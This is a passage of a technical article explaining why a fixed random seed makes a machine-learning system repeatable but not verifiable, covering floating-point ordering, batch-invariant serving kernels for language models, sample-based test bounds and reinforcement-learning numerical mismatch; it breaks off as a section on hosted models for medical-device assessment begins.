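# Repeatability and predictability in machine-learning systems: why a fixed seed does not make behaviour verifiable

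## What repeatable, predictable and verifiable mean

In machine learning, a system is repeatable if it gives the same output every time it receives the same input. It is predictable if someone can correctly say, before running it on an input, what it will do or what limits its behaviour will stay within. Engineers often call a repeatable system "deterministic". Both properties matter to people who test AI systems, certify them or answer for the damage they do, and the two are easy to confuse.

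People often make that mistake when they argue that engineers can check a trained model the way they check any other software, as long as its random seed is fixed. They reason that the model is a fixed list of numbers, and that any randomness in its behaviour comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that expands a starting number (the seed) into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always yields the same sequence, so fixing it makes the model an ordinary function from inputs to outputs.

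The argument has some basis, because ordinary testing relies on repeatability. The AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism*, a guide for developers, starts from the rule that a function that accesses no shared data must return the same value for the same input. *Determinism in software engineering* describes the practical benefit. A developer who has found a bug can rerun the program on the same input with extra logging and be confident of seeing the bug again. If only one of two nearly identical inputs triggers the bug, the developer can follow both runs side by side until they diverge.

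An example from the AI Alliance inadvertently shows that a repeatable test can still be wrong. The AI Alliance gives sin(π) == -1 as something a developer can test automatically without the test ever failing. But the sine of π is 0 (the cosine is -1), so the test would fail identically on every run.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that the field imported the ideal of "same input, same output" wholesale from classical software, and that it does harm when applied to language models. But they also call exact repeatability extremely valuable for debugging and regression testing, so its usefulness to engineers is hardly in dispute. We need to test whether it also lets us predict how a system will behave on untried inputs.

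### The terms

Metrology, the science of measurement, has an official definition of repeatability. It appears in VIM3, the third edition of the vocabulary published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. Repeatability is the closeness of agreement between measurements made under a specified set of conditions. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.20 repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period of time. Reproducibility is the closeness of agreement when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. The draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to ballot in April 2026, keeps separate entries for the two.

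Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, applied these definitions to machine learning. Belz's first example was an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings gave results from 87.2 to 92 grams, largely because conservators had cleaned it in between. The second example was a program that grades essays by language learners. Five teams had produced eight scores for it on the same accuracy measure, ranging from 0.680 to 0.732. Using the original code and its original fixed seed, one researcher got 0.680 on a Mac, then 0.722 with different supporting software inside a Docker container, which packages a program with its software environment.

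A repeatable system gives the same output for the same input as long as its configuration stays fixed. The configuration is everything other than the input that can change the output, including the model's weights, the software, the settings and the hardware. Metrologists treat repeatability as a matter of degree, but this stricter definition is more useful for software.

A system is predictable to the extent that someone can correctly anticipate its output, or some stated property of its output, for inputs it has not yet run on. The same system can be more predictable in one property than in another. For example, nobody can guess the exact wording of a chatbot's reply, but a company might have good grounds for saying it will never contain another customer's card number.

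Physicists have long distinguished predictability from determinism, which some philosophers conflate. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) quotes Karl Popper's definition of scientific determinism as the doctrine that the future state of any closed system can be predicted, and replies that determinism does not imply predictability. In *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, Garland, James and Bradley (2013) assumed that computers are deterministic systems and tried to forecast how heavily running programs would load the memory and processor. Some simple programs were easy to forecast, but the compiler gcc was not. Garland and colleagues conjectured that complexity can in practice overwhelm a deterministic forecasting model.

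In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) hold that unpredictability is intrinsic to machine-learning systems, even "frozen" ones, which stop learning before release. The training data may represent some regions of the input space poorly, leaving the model's behaviour there unpredictable, or the model may fit its training examples too closely and make errors on inputs that fall between them. The researchers add that unpredictability can in turn cause problems of repeatability. This seems to me the wrong way round for most frozen models, because an unexpected output comes back unchanged on every rerun. Their argument is stronger for recurrent models, which carry an internal state from one input to the next, so the same input can give different outputs at different times unless the tester also resets the state.

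Verification means showing that a system meets a written specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.44 verification* defines it as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". The systems engineers' definition in SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* is similar, and adds that the system "was built right". Validation, as defined in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.45 validation*, also requires that the requirements be adequate for an intended use. The example given is a method for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. A model that reads X-rays could pass verification by meeting its written accuracy target on one hospital's archive, but still be useless in a clinic with older scanners.

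"Verifiable" can also mean that users can check how an output was produced, which does not establish that the output is true. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service for running language models on which users can confirm that an output matches the seed and settings the operator declared. Its developers ran a benchmark of 1,000 prompts on two machines with the same type of Nvidia chip and compared digital fingerprints of the prompt, the model's scores and the text. Every fingerprint matched across 10,000 runs. This is good evidence of what the operator ran, and it protects customers against an operator who quietly substitutes a cheaper model.

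### How a seed picks a word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service system has four possible next tokens, with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and -1.0. A formula called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities p:

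p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

Here K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the probabilities when low and flattens them when high.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
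| Ask to clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | -1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

To choose a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. The pseudo-random generator supplies a number u between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token whose stretch of the line contains u. It adds that token to the text and repeats the cycle with new logits.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs instead choose the highest-scoring token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and it needs no random numbers.

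Suppose the generator supplies u = 0.70. At temperature 1, the first stretch ends at 0.637 and the second at 0.839, so the system escalates the case. At temperature 0.5, the first stretch runs to 0.869, so the same u makes the system look up the order. Changing the customer's wording also moves the boundaries, because it changes the logits. The seed fixes the sequence of u's but not which token each one selects, so a seed that gave a sensible reply to one message may not give one to the next.

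All this fits in one line:

y = f(x, s, c)

where y is the output, x the input, s the seed and c the configuration. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model produce identical text if they start from the same input, weights and generator state and if their arithmetic agrees exactly. Equal inputs give equal probabilities, the equal u picks an equal token, and the two texts are still equal when the next step begins.

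What to include in c is partly a choice. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, argues that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that whether a model is deterministic depends on how one defines its inputs and behaviour. If c includes enough, almost any computer program counts as deterministic. On a shared server, c may have to include other customers' requests, in which case a user who controls only x and s would see answers change for no visible reason. This does not apply to batch-invariant software, whose results do not depend on which requests the server processes together.

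The seed controls only part of this variation. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) distinguishes stochastic variation, which probability theory can help describe, from other non-determinism, where it may not help. The paper's example is PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library that decides at run time how to execute code fastest. Those decisions can change the results, and they are not drawn from any distribution the designer specified. In *Determinism Is Optional, Predictability Is Not*, Defour warns against dismissing such numerical effects as negligible noise, because they can sometimes change what a network does.

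### One input many times, or many inputs once

Repeatability is a statement about a single x. Run f on x, s and c today, run it again tomorrow, and the two outputs agree. Verification is a statement about a set of inputs X and a required property P:

for every x in X, the output f(x, s, c) has property P.

The second statement does not follow from the first, however many times the system is rerun on one x. Fixing the seed reduces the work of verification a little, but most of that work is in covering the inputs. If users will run the system with different seeds, someone has to establish P for every x and every s. Fixing s removes the need to check other seeds, but P must still be established for every x.

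The argument from the fixed seed succeeds outright in one situation, when X is small enough for a tester to run every member once. Repeatability then guarantees that each result will hold the next time. A controller with eight on-off switches has 256 possible inputs, so a tester can try them all in an afternoon, which amounts to a proof. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, the same number that Hydari and Iqbal calculate for replies of that length.

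Ordinary software also has enormous input sets, but engineers can verify some of it by reasoning from the code. For example, they can prove that a sorting routine will put any list in order, and the proof still holds if the routine first shuffles the list at random. A trained network has millions or billions of weights instead of readable steps, so the reasoning has to start from something else, such as a bound on how fast the output can change as the input changes (a Lipschitz constant). Whether a useful bound exists depends on f as a whole, not on the seed.

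### An exact rule and a fair coin

A very short program can show the difference between repeatability and predictability. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). The rule involves no randomness, so there is no seed to fix. If x starts at 0.4, the next values are 0.96, 0.1536 and 0.5200, and anyone who repeats the calculation on the same machine with the same program will get the same digits.

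Now start a second run from 0.4000001, one ten-millionth higher.

| Step | Run from 0.4 | Run from 0.4000001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4000000 | 0.4000001 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 | 0.2979 | 0.2980 | 0.0001 |
| 15 | 0.1348 | 0.1325 | 0.0023 |
| 20 | 0.2625 | 0.3614 | 0.0989 |
| 22 | 0.6987 | 0.2837 | 0.4150 |

The first run is a good guide to the second for about fifteen steps, but a poor one by step 20. At step 22 the two values fall on opposite sides of one half for the first time. A program that answered "yes" above one half and "no" below it would then give opposite answers to two inputs that look the same to six decimal places, even though each run still repeats exactly.

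The gap roughly doubles at each step, on average, and 22 doublings multiply it by about four million. Each further decimal place in the starting value therefore extends the useful forecast by only a little more than three steps. A closed formula, sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀), gives the value after n steps from the starting value x₀, but it is just as sensitive to error, because it multiplies any error in the starting angle, arcsin √x₀, by 2ⁿ.

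This map shows that a system can be exactly repeatable even when its results for nearby inputs are almost no help in predicting its result for a new one. A trained network is a different system, and the example does not show that networks are chaotic.

A fair coin is the opposite case. Nobody can repeat a particular toss at will, but anyone can predict that 1,000 tosses will give between 469 and 531 heads and be right about 95% of the time. Casinos and insurers rely on predictions like this.

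Like the coin, the iterated map has predictable long-run frequencies. For almost every starting value, a long run spends one third of its steps below 0.25 and half below 0.5. So it makes little sense to call a system predictable without saying what is being predicted.

### What passing tests support

Most evidence about AI systems comes from tests on samples of inputs, and a simple calculation shows how far a clean record goes. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use. A tester draws n inputs independently from that same population, and the system passes on all of them. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, the tester can reject that value of p as too high to square with the evidence. The largest p that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

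p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95% after a hundred passes without a failure, and 0.30% after a thousand. To rule out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence level, the tester needs about three million passes in a row.

Here n is the number of independently drawn inputs, not the number of runs. Suppose a team runs 100 test inputs 30 times each and gets 3,000 passes. If the system is repeatable, the first pass on each input guarantees the other 29, so the bound is still 2.95%. Passes on 3,000 fresh inputs would have lowered it to 0.1%. If the system is not repeatable, the extra runs would show how often it fails on those 100 inputs.

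Rerunning a repeatable test with the same seed and software gives the same result, so it adds no evidence about the failure rate. This is a problem for the argument that a fixed seed makes behaviour verifiable. A rerun is still useful after a software change, to check that the change broke nothing.

The bound also depends on how the tester drew the inputs. It covers the average failure rate over inputs like those in use, so it no longer applies if the users change, and it does not protect against an attacker who searches for failures. The bound depends on the choice of seeds too. A team that tests with one seed but ships a product that uses a new seed for each request has tested only one of the many ways the product can answer. The sample should consist of pairs of inputs and seeds, drawn as they will occur in use.

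### Three levels of stability

People who ask for "the same output" may want different things. Joshi and colleagues distinguish bitwise determinism, distributional reproducibility and semantic stability. Suppose customers ask a shop's chatbot whether they may return an item after 40 days. The chatbot is bitwise deterministic if every run produces the same reply, bit for bit. It is distributionally reproducible if it answers no in, for example, 97 of 100 runs this month and about as many next month on different hardware. It is semantically stable if its answer keeps the same meaning, even in different words, when customers repeat the question or alter it slightly.

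Joshi and colleagues call the bitwise level the strictest and the semantic level the weakest. That ordering holds for reruns of one fixed question, since identical text has an identical meaning. It fails once the wording of the question may vary. A chatbot can give bitwise identical answers every time a question is repeated and still answer "no" to one phrasing and "yes" to another, so it can be stable at the strictest level without being stable at the weakest. The meaning of the answer is what matters to a customer and for most specifications.

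Their main complaint is that a single deterministic run hides rare behaviour. If a prompt draws a dangerous reply 1% of the time under random sampling, one run has a 99% chance of missing it, and if it does, every rerun with the same seed will miss it too. The zero-failure bound applies here with seeds in place of inputs, so about 300 different seeds give a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once. This is a strong argument against testing with one seed but a weaker one against repeatability, because a tester can record all 300 seeds, replay any run that went wrong and still estimate how often runs go wrong. Hydari and Iqbal similarly recommend seeded runs for diagnosis and many varied runs for measuring how a deployed system behaves.

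Repeatability and predictability can therefore occur together, separately or not at all:

| | Predictable | Not predictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeatable** | A sorting routine: the same list gives the same result, and any list will come out in order | The map 4x(1 − x) after 22 steps, for someone who knows the starting value to six decimal places |
| **Not repeatable** | A fair coin: no toss can be had again, but 1,000 tosses will give close to 500 heads | A program whose result depends on which of two processes finishes first, on a machine whose workload nobody has measured |

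## A language model at temperature zero on a shared server

Greedy decoding has no sampling seed to fix, but the same prompt can still give different texts. In September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that they had sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

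All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth and ended just before his place of birth. The replies first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". They diverged further after that, producing 80 distinct texts in all. The weights, the prompt and the temperature were the same throughout, so something else in the configuration must have changed between requests.

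### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Each addition rounds its result to fit, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is far too small to change the last stored digit of 10²⁰, so rounding removes it and the subtraction gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1.

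The effect also occurs with less extreme numbers. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives), summed them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. A language model repeatedly adds up thousands of products to compute its logits, so adding them in a different order can change the logits slightly.

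### Random thread timing is mostly not the cause

Engineers often attribute the variation to how graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, divide their work. A GPU has many cores running in parallel. If each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on the order in which the cores finish. This operation, called an atomic add, can give a different total on each run.

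A language model rarely uses atomic adds when it generates text. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got bitwise identical results every time, even though the GPU was using floating-point numbers and many parallel cores. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to compute a whole one by itself. When several cores share a sum, the software can combine their partial results in a fixed order with little loss of speed. Atomic adds are more common in training, where some standard routines would be much slower without them.

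A server that handles one request at a time is usually repeatable, but there are exceptions, so its operator has to check. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving language models. Its documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes one step where the developers had to replace atomic adds with a sum in fixed order. The step is part of LoRA, a method of customising a model with a small set of extra weights. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt repeatedly on an Nvidia H100 chip with no other requests on it and still got more than one text. The variation disappeared when they switched off an attention routine from Nvidia's cuDNN library, but they did not establish whether atomic adds were responsible.

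### How other users change the sum

To use the GPU efficiently, a server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch, and requests join and leave the batch as they arrive and finish. The kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU, divide their work according to the size of the batch. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but with a small batch this would leave some cores idle. The kernel then splits each sum between several cores, which changes the order of the additions.

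Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4, 4 and 4. A single core adding from left to right gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and the next two additions also round back to 1230. If two cores add two numbers each, the first gets 1230 after rounding and the second gets 8. Their total, 1238, rounds to 1240. Each method gives the same answer every time it runs, but one gives 1230 and the other 1240.

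Thinking Machines Lab found the same effect on a real GPU. The researchers multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. In exact arithmetic the other rows would not change the first row's results, but those results differed by as much as 1,669.25. The test exaggerates the effect, because its entries run from −1,000 to 1,000 and very large products of opposite sign nearly cancel. Rerunning the script on the same system reproduces the discrepancy, so it is not random noise.

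A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on the size of the batch or on the other requests in it. Most kernels lack this property. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers cannot see or control. An operator who recorded every request and the make-up of every batch could in principle replay the session exactly.

The content of other customers' requests normally has no influence on the output. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that batching affects a request only through the way the GPU groups its additions. The grouping can change with the size of the batch, and also when a busy server reads a long prompt in several chunks or reuses stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words.

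### From a rounding error to a different text

A small change in the logits usually makes no difference to greedy decoding, because the same token still has the highest logit. It can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Qi and colleagues recorded such a case in the H100 runs that varied with a single request. At the 280th token, one logit was 24.5 instead of 24.625, which reversed the order of two competing tokens.

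The model used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The logit had therefore moved by the smallest possible step. The format has only 128 values in that range, so the logits of the two leading tokens can easily be adjacent or equal.

One changed token can change the rest of the reply, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Gond and colleagues measured this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They first ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server receiving six requests per second, and compared the 512-token replies. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some replies matched to the end. After the first difference, most pairs of replies differed again almost immediately.

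These differences sometimes affect the substance of an answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding to run the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, at three levels of server load. Changing only the load altered the text of 790 replies from the model Qwen3-30B-A3B and the final answer to 33 problems. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it altered 484 texts and 16 answers. Qi and colleagues found that 2 of 188 requests to use a software tool produced a different function call when the shape of the batch changed, and a different call can make an AI agent take a different action.

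The overall scores barely changed with server load. Qwen3-30B-A3B got between 93.7% and 94.0% of the GSM8K problems right at all three loads. As with the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses, the total was easier to predict than the individual results were to repeat. But a developer comparing two versions of a model could mistake the effect of a change in server load for a small improvement in the model.

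Image generators have the same problem. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, generated pictures from fixed prompts and seeds, first alone and then in batches. With SDXL, a popular generator, all 888 batched images differed from the versions generated alone, though usually slightly. Another model, HiDream-O1, produced the same images alone and in batches in two of the three number formats they tried. Exact replays of the same batch matched bit for bit for all six models. Most of the changed pictures were as good as the originals, but some that contained digits or counters were visibly worse.

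### Making the result independent of the batch

The most direct remedy is to rewrite the kernels so that they add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab identified three operations in a language model that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens. For matrix multiplication, the researchers divided the work the same way for every batch size, which made it about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

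Attention was harder because the number of earlier tokens grows as the reply gets longer. To keep all the cores busy, a standard kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and a different number of pieces another time. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the size of each piece at, for example, 256 tokens, so 1,000 tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

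With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. This is strong evidence that the diagnosis was right, although the experiment used a single prompt and so cannot show how often replies to other prompts would diverge. Identical replies do not show that the biography was accurate, because an error, such as a claim that Feynman was born in Boston, would also have appeared in all 1,000.

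A server running Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with the ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant ones. After the researchers improved the attention kernel, it took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than with the ordinary kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the version built for SGLang, another open-source serving program.

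Gond and colleagues object that this slows down everyone in a batch, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. In their test, a server with 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required repeatable output, SGLang had to run the whole batch on its slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

Engineers have since reduced the overhead considerably. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI built batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving, and describes their overhead in text generation as negligible (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). It uses two attention kernels for different loads, and both add numbers in the same order.

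Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs often vary because the serving program switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine this choice and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The highest figures came from servers so overloaded that their queues kept growing. When Xin and colleagues kept the queues stable in two of the worst cases, the deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as Detent.

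Another approach keeps the existing kernels and gives them batches of constant shape. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pads each batch with empty places up to a fixed size. Padding wastes computation when a server has few requests. When Qi and colleagues tested a similar scheme with 256 places and only four requests, it took more than three times as long as ordinary batching. Their own system, BlockLock, instead gives each request a row of fixed width in a batch of fixed size. Its main version added 5% to 7% to vLLM's running time, but BlockLock does not guarantee equal results if the operator changes the batch size.

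Operators can get repeatable output, often with a modest loss of speed, but they usually have to enable it. In vLLM, for example, batch invariance is still a beta feature and is off by default.

### Decode, verify and roll back

Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 system lets the server generate text in the ordinary, unrepeatable way and then corrects the tokens that would not repeat. It relies on the observations that most tokens come out the same whatever the batch, and that most existing kernels always add in the same order when their input has the same shape.

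The server first processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other users' prompts, so the first token of the reply is repeatable. It then generates a few more tokens, say three, at full speed in a normal batch. To check them, it feeds all four tokens back through the model in a single pass of fixed shape, which computes the token the model would choose at each of the next four positions. Because the shape of this pass never varies, its results do not depend on the server's load.

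If the three fast tokens match the checking pass's choices, the server releases them to the user, along with the fourth token that the pass produced. If the first fast token matches but the second does not, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the checking pass's choice, discards the third and continues from there. Each pass adds at least one final token, so the process cannot get stuck.

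The server must also correct the intermediate results it stores for each token in the KV cache, which it keeps to avoid computing them again. Even if the fast path chose the right tokens, its results may be rounded slightly differently, which could change a later choice between two nearly tied tokens. LLM-42 therefore overwrites the fast path's results with those from the checking pass.

Checking is fast because the model can process many known tokens in parallel, whereas it must generate new ones one at a time. Checking short windows of tokens uses the GPU inefficiently, but checking long ones wastes more work after a mismatch. When Gond and colleagues checked 32 tokens of one request at a time, the server had to recompute 6.8% of its tokens, compared with 46.4% when they checked 256. They settled on checking short windows from several requests together.

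When 4,096 everyday chat requests all required repeatable output, the server rolled back 96 times. On the same number of scientific documents, it rolled back 3,351 times and recomputed 11% of its tokens. The main advantage is that users who do not need repeatability can opt out, including those who agree with Joshi and colleagues that variation is valuable. When one of 11 requests required repeatable output, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, more than twice as many as SGLang's deterministic mode.

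This advantage has since shrunk. Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with Detent on live chat traffic. LLM-42 was 15% to 20% slower even when it made only 2% of the requests repeatable and Detent made all of them repeatable. When every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42 took four to five times as long as Detent. LLM-42 remained slightly faster only on bulk processing of long documents when at most a fifth of the requests needed repeatable output.

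The checking pass that Gond and colleagues call a verifier compares the model's output with the output the same model produces when the order of addition is fixed. It does not compare the reply with a specification, so a false statement will pass if the model makes it both times.

### A proof of repeatability

Tests like these can show that a server gave the same output under the loads tested. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that a server would do so under any load, and they first had to define that property.

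Their definition fixes a configuration W, which includes the weights, the number formats and every aspect of the hardware and software that can affect the result. Take any two runs of the server under W, and one request from each. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two prompts, and s₁ and s₂ the initial states of the samplers, the parts of the program that choose tokens. The server is deterministic if

p₁ = p₂ and s₁ = s₂ together imply (ℓ₁(i), y₁(i)) = (ℓ₂(i), y₂(i)) for every position i that both runs reach.

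Here ℓ(i) is the full list of logits at position i and y(i) is the chosen token. The logits must agree in every bit, so two runs that produce the same text can still violate the definition. The definition applies at any temperature, since equal sampler states include equal seeds. It does not require the server to start or finish a reply.

Qin and colleagues then tested vLLM and SGLang against this standard with two models, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B, on one Nvidia H200 GPU. They changed the batch, divided prompts into chunks of different sizes, and reused stored results from earlier requests. They also compared the logits computed while the model generated a reply with those computed when the same text was in a prompt.

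On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons with each of two sets of attention kernels, FlashAttention-3 and Triton. SGLang's deterministic mode passed them all with FlashAttention-3. With Triton it passed every batch and chunk test, but matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between writing and reading. On Gemma3-4B, every production mode failed some tests of each type:

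| Server and mode (Gemma3-4B) | Attention kernels | Batch changed: matches out of 296 | Prompt in chunks: out of 90 | Writing against reading: out of 384 | Stored results reused: out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | FlashAttention-3 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention-3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, default | FlashAttention-3 | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
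| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention-3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Part of the explanation is that Gemma3-4B sometimes restricts attention to a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention-3 uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether it needs to apply the window, and the result also changes how it divides the sums. One user's long document can therefore alter the arithmetic for every other text in the batch.

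A mismatch in the logits often leaves the text unchanged, and Qin and colleagues say the differences are not necessarily bugs. vLLM's documentation lists the models on which its developers have checked batch invariance, and Gemma 3 is not among them. But the results show that a mode can be repeatable with one model and not with another, so an operator cannot rely on the name of a setting to guarantee repeatability.

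Vosti, the server that Qin and colleagues wrote, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It also comes with a two-part proof that a computer checks. The first part covers the engine, the program that schedules requests and manages stored results. It shows that every stored result always equals what the model would compute for that part of the text from scratch. This is true when the server starts, because nothing is stored yet, and the proof shows that no step the engine can take will make it false.

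In the second part, a program checks that each kernel carries out the same operations on the same numbers in the same order whether it processes a row in a batch or alone. If it does, the results are equal to the last bit.

Together, the two parts show that the logits depend only on the configuration and the text so far. The same induction that Hydari and Iqbal used then shows that the texts are identical. Hydari and Iqbal had to assume that the arithmetic agreed exactly, but Qin and colleagues proved it for a working server.

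The proof still assumes that the compiler, the GPU and the translation between its two parts work correctly, and that no number in the attention calculation becomes infinite, which the server does not check. It covers only a single GPU and excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks. In some of these designs the sub-networks have limited capacity, so other users' tokens can affect a result directly. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but in a simulated series of long conversations it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default settings of both vLLM and SGLang.

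Qin and colleagues state that their definition does not require functional correctness. They give the example of a server that sets every logit to zero and always returns token number zero, which would satisfy the definition but be useless.

Qin and colleagues have proved that a language model's server can be repeatable, giving the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. Their theorem covers every possible prompt, so it is a genuine case of verification over a set of inputs far too large to test. However, it does not establish what the answer will say. The proof does not depend on the values of the weights, so it would apply equally to a model of the same design whose weights were random numbers and whose output was gibberish.

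### What repeatable inference is good for

Repeatability still helps with debugging. If a model produces a bad answer on a busy server, an engineer who reruns the prompt on a quiet one may never see it again. With batch-invariant kernels, the engineer can reproduce the answer from just the prompt, the settings and the seed (if there was one), without reconstructing what requests other customers were sending at the time.

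Regression tests, which check that a software update has not changed existing behaviour, benefit in the same way. On an ordinary server, a reply may change because of the update or because of the load. Batch invariance removes load as a cause, so a changed reply points to the update, provided the rest of the configuration, including the number of GPUs, has stayed the same. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, point out that splitting a model across more GPUs also changes the order of addition, and that ordinary batch-invariant kernels do not prevent this. They designed kernels that add in the same tree-shaped order for any number of GPUs.

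Reinforcement learning is perhaps the most valuable use. A model writes answers, a scoring program grades them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The trainer needs the probability each token had when the model wrote it. But the writing and the training usually run on different software, which rounds differently, so the trainer works with slightly wrong probabilities. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the probabilities from an ordinary server and trainer matched exactly for only 1% to 48% of tokens.

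Small numerical mismatches between server and trainer can ruin a training run. Xin and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With ordinary software, its average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and its score on a competition mathematics test fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With bitwise matching, the run remained stable through step 600 and its reward reached 0.843. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) relays a similar report from the company Fireworks about a much larger model, GLM-5.2. Its reward collapsed around step 20 when the numerics differed, while a matched run stayed stable. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* found a milder effect in a small model, which earned a lower reward over 100 steps when the kernels did not match.

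Thinking Machines Lab also saw a training run collapse when it ignored the mismatch. Training stayed stable when the lab made the server and trainer match to the last bit, but it also stayed stable with a standard statistical correction that reweights each token according to how far the server's and trainer's probabilities differ.

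## Fourteen commercial deployments asked the same question repeatedly

Customers of a hosted language model usually cannot switch on batch invariance themselves, as the model's operator can, and have to rely on the settings the provider offers. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured how repeatable hosted models are in practice.

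The manufacturer of a medical device has to show from documents that the device meets each regulatory requirement, and an expert judges whether it meets each one. Suzuki wanted a language model to draft each judgment for the expert, with a label (Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine), a short reason and word-for-word quotations from the documents.

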